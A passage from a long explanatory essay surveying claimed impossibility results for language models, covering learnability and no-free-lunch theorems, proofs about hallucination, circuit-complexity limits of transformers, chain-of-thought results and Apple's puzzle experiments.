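4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M will find a program noticeably better than chance within a reasonable number of runs. If none exists, no program short enough can beat chance, and the tests will show this. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules this out, so no such M exists.

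Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" that differ from people in exponentially many situations, however good they look in casual tests. They also argue that building vision, language and reasoning separately and then joining them would not help, because that would amount to a fast way of building the whole, which they argue is impossible.

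### What the proof leaves out

The objection of Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, concerns the moment when M receives the samples from the puzzle. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on those samples, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and the photographs people look at have regularities that random dots lack. The proof needs a method that works on every distribution of data that a fast process can generate. In symbols, van Rooij and colleagues proved the first of these statements and announced the second:

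¬∃ M such that, for every distribution D, M learns D

¬∃ M such that M learns D(human)

A proof that a problem is hard in general does not show that a particular case of it is hard. Guerzhoy gives the example of the satisfiability problem, which is to find values for variables that make every logical condition in a list true. The problem is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when each condition mentions at most two variables.

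He also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. The mathematics is not specific to people, so if one replaces "behaviour" with "label", the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. Guerzhoy's simpler example is deciding whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would rule this out too, although it is easy to learn for pictures of any size. This example avoids a possible objection to the first, that the theorem is about how difficulty grows with n, whereas ImageNet is one fixed task.

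Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound, but the bound does not hold. They argue that they made Dr. Ingenia's job easier than any real engineer's, and in most respects they did, by assuming clean data and a very low pass mark. But they also required a method that copes with any distribution, which makes the job harder than learning from people.

Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. One way would be to define "human-like" mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn, which nobody has done. Another would be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results no learner could predict. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards. Guerzhoy replies that people would need pen and paper for such a calculation, and that if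 the data included the written steps, learning might become easy. If the data left out something essential, such as a secret key, learning would be impossible but also uninteresting. (Another person who saw only the scrambled results couldn't learn to predict them either.)

He does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time, only that the question is still open.

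Van Rooij's group has not given a convincing answer. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij stressed that the distribution is not completely arbitrary, since a fast process must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows strings of gibberish that no person would produce. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his critique in 2026. In the same year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from van Rooij's group, repeated that AGI through machine learning is intractable and added that the sun will die out first, but it did not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

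The Ingenia theorem establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known something close to that since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues may still be right that present systems look human only in undemanding tests, but the theorem doesn't support that claim, so the evidence has to come from the tests.

### No free lunch

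A learner succeeds on some patterns and fails on others because of its inductive bias, its built-in preference for certain kinds of explanation. The most general results on this point are the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose the answers to three yes-or-no questions fully describe any object, so there are eight possible objects. A learner has seen the correct labels for seven of them. Exactly two rules fit those labels, one that labels the eighth object "yes" and one that labels it "no". If all rules are equally likely to be correct, the learner has a 50% chance of labeling the eighth object correctly, whatever method it uses and however many of the other labels it has seen.

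The theorem depends on treating all rules as equally likely. As the security company Pentera explains, vastly more of the possible rules lack structure than have it. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million objects, and for almost all rules the shortest full description is a list of about a million labels. No one can learn such a rule from part of the list. Real problems are rarely like that, and a learner whose bias suits them can do well. Convolutional networks learn to recognise photographs easily because their design builds in assumptions that are true of photographs. Training can also supply a suitable bias, as it did for the networks that Gupta and colleagues taught to judge sameness.

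The theorems therefore rule out a learner that is best at everything, but matching a human doesn't require one. Brains are also learners with biases, so the theorems apply to them too. Pessimists can still point out that mathematics doesn't guarantee that a transformer trained on text has the right bias for everything people do, and Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right one. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a given design has the right bias.

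### Errors on infinitely many questions

Language models sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that are false, called hallucinations. In 2024 Xu and colleagues published a proof that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a slightly stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They treat a language model as any program h that turns one string of text into another, and the truth as a rule F that gives a set of acceptable answers F(s) for each question s. The model hallucinates on s if h(s) is not in F(s). They prove that there is some F, with at least one acceptable answer to every question, for which every possible language model hallucinates on infinitely many questions.

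The proof uses diagonalisation, which a small table of three models' answers to three questions can illustrate. Reversing the answers along the diagonal gives the "truth".

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and model 3 on question 3. The same method works for an infinite list of models, and applying it to each model on infinitely many questions makes every model wrong infinitely often.

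So every model fails on some question, but not necessarily the same one. Every question in the table has at least one model that answers it correctly. The proof also constructs its "truth" purely to contradict the models on the list, and nobody has shown that the facts people ask about resemble it. In the original proof, some program could compute this truth and would never hallucinate, but that program isn't on the list. The version by Suzuki and colleagues puts every program on the list, so no program can compute the truth.

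Suzuki and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to contradict this one. For any truth F, and for any distribution of questions, there is a method of training that makes the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes:

Pr[h(s) ∉ F(s)] < ε

The conditions are that the training examples are correct, come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask, and are numerous enough. Both theorems can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose users choose a whole number, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3, and so on. A model that fails on every number above 20 fails on infinitely many inputs, but users will choose one of them only about once in a million tries.

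The proof uses a deliberately crude training method that stores every question and answer in a dictionary, repeats the stored answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise returns nothing. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters, and real prompts are far longer. Suzuki and colleagues show that without assumptions about language, no method can do much better than this in the worst case.

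They conclude that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a limit from computability theory. That seems right, but hallucination may still be more than an engineering shortfall. If a task needs more data than the world contains, it is subject to a fundamental limit, provided the claim specifies realistic resources. To find out whether language models face such a limit, researchers have to consider what the questions and facts are like.

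### Facts seen once, and the option of not answering

Kalai and Vempala came closer to this in 2024. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) reports that they proved a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate of at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things are true. The theorem concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a calibrated model that produces birthdays will get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

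The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data left out, so a calibrated model must assign about that much probability to facts it has never seen. If those facts follow no pattern, the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false. Unlike the diagonal argument, this argument gives an error rate that researchers can estimate from real data. The limit is real, but it applies only to models that must produce an answer and keep their probabilities calibrated.

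In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the theory and turned to the question of why models go on guessing after further training. They blamed the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a birthday therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. They proposed announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

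p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

With a 75% confidence threshold, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that guesses with 10% confidence would lose 2.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues concluded that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the time, was right 24% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, was right 22% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. These error rates are much higher than one would expect on everyday questions. The newer model was wrong about a third as often, with only slightly fewer correct answers, so a large part of the older model's error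 rate came from a policy of guessing, which developers can change. Abstaining still has a drawback, because the newer model left more than half the questions unanswered.

### Papers that collect "fundamental limits"

Several recent papers combine results like these into a general case against LLMs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that scaling cannot remove five failings: hallucination, poor use of long texts, weak reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents, and a poor match between words and images.

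Their case on hallucination begins with the diagonal argument, but their proof that each model fails infinitely often contains a slip. It assigns question k to the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one question and the proof guarantees only one error per model. Assigning each model infinitely many questions would fix this. They then turn to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a language model answered this wrongly for only finitely many programs. Someone could put the right answers for those programs in a table, check the table first, and use the model for everything else. The combination would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

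Mohsin and colleagues consider this relevant in practice because users ask whether a loop in their code will end. But Turing's theorem concerns a single method that works for all programs, and many ordinary loops are easy to judge. The proof also requires a yes or no answer every time, so the contradiction disappears if "I can't tell" is acceptable when the question is too hard.

Another of their theorems shows that the number of examples needed to learn independent facts, each as random as a coin toss, grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. This is correct and matters for obscure details, but people can't work out such facts by reasoning either. They look up a stranger's telephone number, for example, and a model with a search tool can do the same.

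The evidence for the remaining failings is of a different kind. Mohsin and colleagues attribute poor use of long texts partly to "positional under-training", which means that a model has had too little training on information at certain positions in a long text. They suggest a training schedule to correct this, which makes it an engineering shortfall, even though it appears in a list that also includes the halting problem.

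Karpowicz limits the scope of his theorems more carefully than his title suggests. He models the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. Ideally, the answer would meet four conditions: it would report the parts' knowledge truthfully, create no more confidence than they supplied, draw on every relevant part, and be the best that the available knowledge allows. Using a theorem from the economics of auctions, he proves that no way of combining the parts can meet all four conditions when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. The conditions no longer conflict when there is no such competition.

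Karpowicz uses "hallucination" to mean an answer given with more confidence than the network's parts justify. Such an answer may be correct, and he states that the theorem does not show it must be false. His own example suggests that this may matter little to a user. Someone asks how negotiations between two countries ended, and the model has information that they were discussing trade but none about the outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't have information about the result. Karpowicz counts this reply as a compromise because the user may find it unsatisfying, though most people would call it the right answer.

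The obstacle that Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, describe is in the prompt. If a user's words cannot distinguish between two tasks, the model will treat them alike, however good it is. In their main example, a patient's pain can have any value from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Every level of pain within an interval of width 0.1 leads to the same report. The best available guess is the midpoint of the interval, and the average squared error is then

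0.1² / 12 ≈ 0.0008

which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03. More training cannot reduce it. This is a valid argument of the same form as the one about sorting apples from black-and-white photographs. But a doctor who had only the number would make the same error, as Mguni and colleagues acknowledge, and a doctor would normally ask another question or examine the patient. They themselves suggest that images and external memory may reduce the problem. They prove a second limit for models whose developers forbid certain outputs, for example by capping how strongly a model may recommend urgent care. That limit is as permanent as the developers' policy.

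### Whether people fall under the same theorems

These results are general because they leave something unrestricted, such as the data, the questions or the definition of truth. Most of them apply to people too, because they have no restriction specific to machines.

| Result | What it leaves unrestricted | Does it cover people? |
|---|---|---|
| Ingenia theorem | The data, which may follow any pattern that a fast process can generate | Yes, if brains are computers: people cannot learn every such pattern |
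| No free lunch | The rule to be learned, with all rules equally likely | Yes |
| Diagonal argument about hallucination | The truth, which may contradict every program on a list | Yes, if a program could reproduce a person's answers |
| Halting problem | The programs in question, with no option to abstain | Yes, on the same condition |
| Facts seen once | The facts, which need have no pattern | Yes, for someone who has to answer every question |
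| Limited prompts | The tasks, which may outnumber the possible prompts | Yes, for someone who receives the same prompt |

The Lucas-Penrose argument is the exception, since it is meant to exclude people, which it does by assuming that they are consistent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that human thought requires solving the frame problem has a similar difficulty. The frame problem is roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. It is intractable in its general form, but Guerzhoy points out that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. If people manage with approximate solutions, its intractability is no reason to think machines could not.

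Guerzhoy also uses the existence of people as evidence against intractability arguments in general. If human beings are physical systems, then a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either an exponentially unlikely event took place here or P = NP, meaning that problems commonly assumed to be hard have fast solutions. He considers the second easier to believe. A pessimist could instead claim only that producing human-level language takes enormous resources, not that it is intractable. Evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so the task could be tractable in the mathematical sense and still be far beyond any company's budget.

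## Proofs about particular network designs

Most theorems about all learners also apply to people. A proof about one network design applies to fewer systems, but it can show that the design cannot do a task people find easy. Researchers can then try to get around the limit by changing the design, as they did with the perceptron and later with the transformer.

### A single threshold unit

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. Its basic part is the threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, it outputs 1 when

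w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A threshold unit could compute it only if its weights satisfied four inequalities:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the top and bottom ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. The two results contradict each other, so no weights work, and more training or better data would not help.

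A hidden layer of two units between the inputs and the output removes the problem:

- h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 (at least one input is on)
- h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 (both inputs are on)
- output = 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5

When one input is on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. When both inputs are on, h₁ and h₂ cancel, and when neither is on, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, so the output is 0 in either case. The impossibility proof is still correct, but it covers only a single unit.

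### What Minsky and Papert proved

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert acknowledged that networks of threshold units can compute any function of yes-or-no inputs. The book is more careful than the popular account, in which they killed off neural networks by publishing the XOR proof. They studied networks with one layer of detectors between the inputs and the output. Each detector could compute any function of the inputs it received, but it connected to only some of them. Such networks were much easier to build than fully connected ones.

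One of their main theorems concerns parity, which is whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. (XOR is the parity of two inputs.) They proved that a network of this kind cannot compute the parity of n inputs unless at least one detector connects to all n. Suppose that each detector connects to at most k inputs. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. Parity depends on how many inputs are on, not on which ones. One can therefore average the weights over every reordering of the inputs, and the averaged network still computes parity. Its total now depends only on m, the number of inputs that are on.
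2. This total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. For example, detectors with two inputs can count active pairs, of which there are m(m − 1)/2, but they cannot contribute anything of a higher degree.
3. The total has to be above the threshold for m = 1, 3, 5 and so on, but not for m = 0, 2, 4 and so on. It therefore crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n.
4. A polynomial of degree k crosses any given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

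A network can get around the theorem by connecting every hidden unit to all the inputs. With n inputs and n threshold units, where unit hⱼ turns on if at least j inputs are on, the sum h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 when an even number are. The XOR network above is the two-input case. A network can also limit each unit to a few inputs and use more layers. Small XOR networks can combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand inputs.

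Minsky and Papert doubted that extra layers would help much, but they had no proof. They called their view that the extension was "sterile" an intuitive judgment. In a 1971 report, they wrote of a network whose hidden units were themselves threshold units, "We believe that it can do little more than can a low order perceptron", meaning one whose detectors each connect to few inputs. But a network with threshold hidden units can compute parity, which a low-order perceptron cannot.

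Their more serious doubt was about training. Rosenblatt and his colleagues had shown that a single-layer perceptron would eventually learn any task its weights could represent, but nobody had an equally good rule for hidden layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues, who had trained networks with hidden layers, wrote that this pessimism "was misplaced". Minsky and Papert replied in their 1988 edition that little of significance had changed since 1969. They predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, would fail to scale up. That prediction was wrong, since developers now use gradient descent to train language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The parity theorem remains true, but anyone who treated it as support for the prediction was generalizing from networks with one layer of small detectors to all neural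 networks.

### Why one pass through a transformer is shallow

A transformer's number of layers is fixed before it receives any input. For each token, a layer calculates a new list of numbers from the lists that the layer below holds for that token and the tokens before it. The top layer's list for the last token determines the next token. Calculations within a layer don't depend on one another, so the hardware can do them all at once. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can depend on one another in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input adds calculations to each layer but doesn't add layers.

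For example, suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of a hundred instructions, each of which rearranges all five. The obvious way to find the final order is to apply the instructions one at a time. A network with fifty layers can't finish this way if each layer applies one instruction, but it could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in seven rounds. This method also needs more rounds as the list grows, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't use it on long enough lists. Nobody knows for certain whether some cleverer method needs only a fixed number of rounds.

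Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem belongs to this class if circuits with the following properties can solve it for inputs of every length n:

- The depth of the circuit, meaning the longest path from an input to the output, stays the same however large n is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
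- The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or a threshold (whether at least a given number of their inputs are on), and each can have any number of inputs.

The parity network with n threshold units meets these conditions. Multiplying two long numbers is also in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, an assumption Merrill and Sabharwal consider realistic.

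The cup problem is probably outside TC⁰. It belongs to NC¹, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a TC⁰ solution would make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Other problems that are probably outside TC⁰ include deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, solving systems of linear equations, and planning in general. In each case, the claim also depends on an unproved conjecture.

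Some of these results depend on how one models the arithmetic. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes constant precision and rounding after every addition. Under these assumptions, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, the version of TC⁰ without threshold gates. Parity is provably outside AC⁰, so the proof that one pass cannot compute it doesn't rely on a conjecture.

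These are worst-case results for exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve short cases easily. He and colleagues measured how short the cases had to be for small networks to solve them. They used a version of the cup problem with sixty possible rearrangements and trained networks to answer without writing any steps. Each network could track only a limited number of rearrangements, and the limit rose with the number of layers, from about 8 with two layers to about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

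### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their 2022 theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as in a chain of thought. Such a model passes through all its layers again for each token in the chain, so a thousand tokens give it a thousand passes in sequence.

To find the parity of 1011, for instance, a model can write the parity of the first digit, then of the first two, and so on, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new token depends only on the previous one and the next digit, so a shallow network can produce it. Li and colleagues generalised this to any circuit. At each step the transformer looks up the two values a gate needs, computes the gate's output and writes it down for later steps to use. A chain of T tokens can therefore imitate a circuit of T gates, however deep the circuit is.

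Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the extra passes. A chain of thought gives a network more information during training, because it includes the intermediate results as well as the answer. They therefore trained some networks to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in. On the cup problem, those networks mostly scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options, while networks with a chain of thought solved it.

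He and colleagues made a similar comparison after training. With a chain, their small networks solved the sixty-rearrangement problem perfectly at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler of the same length, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Filler makes the input longer but carries no results from one pass to the next.

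Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. This drop is weaker evidence that the problems require serial work, because nobody knows how well the best possible one-pass network would do on them, and developers had trained these models to write a chain before answering.

The intermediate results need not be words. According to He and colleagues, a model could also gain depth by running the same layers repeatedly or by revising a whole draft many times, as long as the number of repetitions grows with the input. If the number is fixed, the original limit still applies, though it may only become a problem on larger inputs.

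### How many steps are enough

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what chains of thought of different lengths add to what a transformer can compute. Its constructions use slightly idealised transformers, for example with attention that gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can do | An example beyond it | Conjecture required |
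|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Rearranging five cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with very little memory | Finding whether a one-way route exists | L ≠ NL, which concerns memory |
| About n | At least anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cup problem | Any problem that takes much more than n² steps on a computer | None |
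| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in such a number of steps (the class P) | Satisfiability | P ≠ NP |

A chain of about log n tokens adds little because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain of that length in parallel. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only n possible chains of length log₂ n. Longer chains have too many possibilities for this to work.

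Proofs that a transformer can do a task don't depend on a conjecture, because they show how to construct one that does it. Most proofs that transformers can't do something assume a conjecture, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought exist. Some recent proofs of limits avoid these conjectures.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied an idealised transformer in which each attention head, the part of a layer that selects information from other positions, draws on exactly one position at a time. They proved that to compute parity, multiply or find a median, such a transformer needs a chain of thought whose length is at least proportional to that of the input. If the chain were much shorter, one could fix a fraction of the input bits so that no head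 drew on the rest, and the answer would no longer depend on them. That is impossible for parity, which always depends on every bit.

Real attention heads can average over many positions, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Amiri and colleagues argue that heads in actual language models often concentrate on a few positions. When they trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, the models could still solve the task by writing only every second or third parity, but longer gaps caused failures. This fits the theorem, which allows a chain to be a fixed fraction of the input's length.

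An even more general limit comes from Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*. They prove that allowing slightly more steps always lets transformers solve some new problems:

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)), for any ε > 0

CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with a chain of about r(n) tokens, where r(n) is at least n. For example, transformers can solve some problems with n^1.01 tokens that they cannot solve with n.

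The proof relies on computers and transformers being able to imitate each other. A computer can imitate a transformer's chain of t tokens in at most about t³ steps, and a transformer can imitate t computer steps with about t tokens. By a classical theorem, computers can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³, so transformers can solve more with t⁹ tokens than with t. Le and colleagues then narrow this gap by adding filler symbols to the input, which makes the same chain shorter relative to the input. If a small increase in tokens didn't let transformers solve more problems, this padding would imply that the next small increase didn't either, and so on up to t⁹, contradicting the result for t and t⁹ tokens.

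A long enough chain of thought therefore removes any particular limit in P, but no fixed length is enough for every problem. The same is true of an ordinary computer's running time. Someone who cites the one-pass theorems to show that reasoning models cannot reason in sequence is applying them to the wrong class of system. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes a proof that a transformer with an unlimited chain can imitate any computer program. An optimist who applies that proof to a product with a limited context and a price per token makes a similar mistake.

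### Claims that transformers cannot compose functions

Function composition means applying one function to the result of another, as when one finds someone's maternal grandmother by looking up the person's mother and then her mother. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication and on puzzles with many dependent steps, and found that GPT-4 did worse as the number of steps grew. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, describe the study's conclusion as a claim that language models lack the expressive power to compute such functions, and attribute a similar view to a 2024 paper by Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou.

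The argument is easiest to follow for a single layer. Suppose the prompt lists thousands of people and their mothers, then asks for one person's maternal grandmother. The last position can collect the name of that person's mother, but it needs that name before it can look up the grandmother, and everything it collects in that layer arrives at the same time. Unless it has room for the whole list, it cannot reliably find the grandmother. A second layer can look her up using the name that the first layer found.

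Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the argument to any fixed number of layers in 2024, without using a conjecture. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports, they proved that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out a certain sequence of dependent look-ups whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits of precision and n is the length of the prompt. The exponent shrinks extremely fast as layers are added. Consider a tiny transformer with two layers, one head of size 64 and 16 bits of precision. The left side is 1,024 and the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 1,024²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷⁰. The proof is an important advance in theory, but it cannot explain why GPT-4 failed at multiplication.

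The same theorem shows that writing down intermediate results makes these tasks much easier. A model that first writes the mother's name can look up the grandmother in its next pass. The composition claim therefore holds only for what a model can do before it writes anything. This limit still matters for models that always answer at once, such as Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 for jobs like classifying and routing requests. He and colleagues expect one pass to be enough for those jobs, but not for problems like the cups.

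Models that can run code can also avoid these limits. Raju and Netrapalli note that language models can easily write programs for long multiplication and the other puzzles in this debate. An ordinary computer then does the serial work, so only the computer's limits apply to that part. But this is a model with tools rather than a transformer alone, and it works only if the model can turn the task into a correct program.

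### Whether training finds the solution

Training may never find a solution that a transformer can express. For example, a transformer can express parity in one pass if its precision grows with the input, yet transformers consistently struggle to learn it on long strings. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, cited by Amiri and colleagues, attribute this difficulty to parity's sensitivity, since flipping any one bit reverses the answer. A network that sensitive to every bit needs weights so finely balanced that a small change to them ruins the result, so gradient descent rarely settles there. With a chain of thought, each step depends on only a couple of bits, and the difficulty largely disappears.

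He and colleagues found another case when they replaced their sixty rearrangements with a different set of sixty operations, for which a shallow circuit can always give the right answer. On sequences of 128 operations, the networks without a chain still scored only about 25%. These networks had learned the part of the answer that comes from counting and guessed the rest.

Training can also fail to teach a network to use a shorter chain. When He and colleagues had their networks write only some of the intermediate results of the original problem, the networks were no more accurate than guessing, and only the full chain worked. They present this as a sign that the chain must grow with the input, but a chain half as long also grows with the input. Each of its steps would combine only a few rearrangements, which a network can do in one pass. Its failure therefore looks like a shortfall in training,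 and the theorems don't predict it.

Reinforcement learning on final answers adds a complication, because very different methods can earn the same reward. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) studies a task of following links in a chain. It shows that a single-layer transformer can do this by writing one link at a time, but that long, wasteful routes can also earn a high reward. As the title indicates, whether training leads to step-by-step reasoning depends on the data.

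### Whether it works reliably at an acceptable cost

Even a model that has learned a suitable method may not carry it out reliably. He and colleagues gave the sixty-rearrangement problem to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, as a question about turning an object, and included the effect of every rotation in the prompt. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations, 29% after eight, and at most 7.5% on longer sequences. The small networks trained on this one problem were perfect at 128 steps, so the transformer design cannot explain the larger model's errors.

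Raju and Netrapalli suggest that many failures on long, repetitive tasks come from small errors in attention that build up until the model picks a wrong token. In their tests, accuracy fell as tasks got longer, even when the prompt supplied the algorithm. On multiplication, they reduced the errors by having a model label each digit with its place in the number. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. A different prompt cannot increase what the network design can express, so at least part of the original failure was an engineering shortfall.

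A correct method can require too much computation to be practical. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding a one-way route uses a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the square of the input's length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is about a million tokens of working. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so a single attention head would make about half a trillion comparisons. An ordinary program can solve the same problem in a tiny fraction of a second. Merrill and Sabharwal consider running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes "likely intractable in practice", although Amiri and colleagues note that some models already write millions of tokens for a single task.

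## Experiments that make a problem longer

Researchers test how reliably models can follow a method to the end by making a problem longer while keeping its rules the same. Apple published the best-known experiment of this kind in June 2025. A rebuttal, written mostly by a chatbot, was published within days, and other groups then repeated the tests with their own changes.

### Apple's four puzzles

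*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi became the most disputed of these. A stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

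In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding forward or jumping over one another, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

The Apple researchers preferred puzzles to published mathematics tests because models may have seen those tests in training. On the AIME, an American school competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 but the models did worse, which would make sense if the 2024 questions were in their training data.

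"The Illusion of Thinking" compared each reasoning model with a close relative that answers without a long chain of thought. The pairs were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

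On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, they mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made a mistake by about the fourth move. The same model was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves.

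Shojaee and colleagues had three further reasons for thinking that something was wrong with the reasoning itself:

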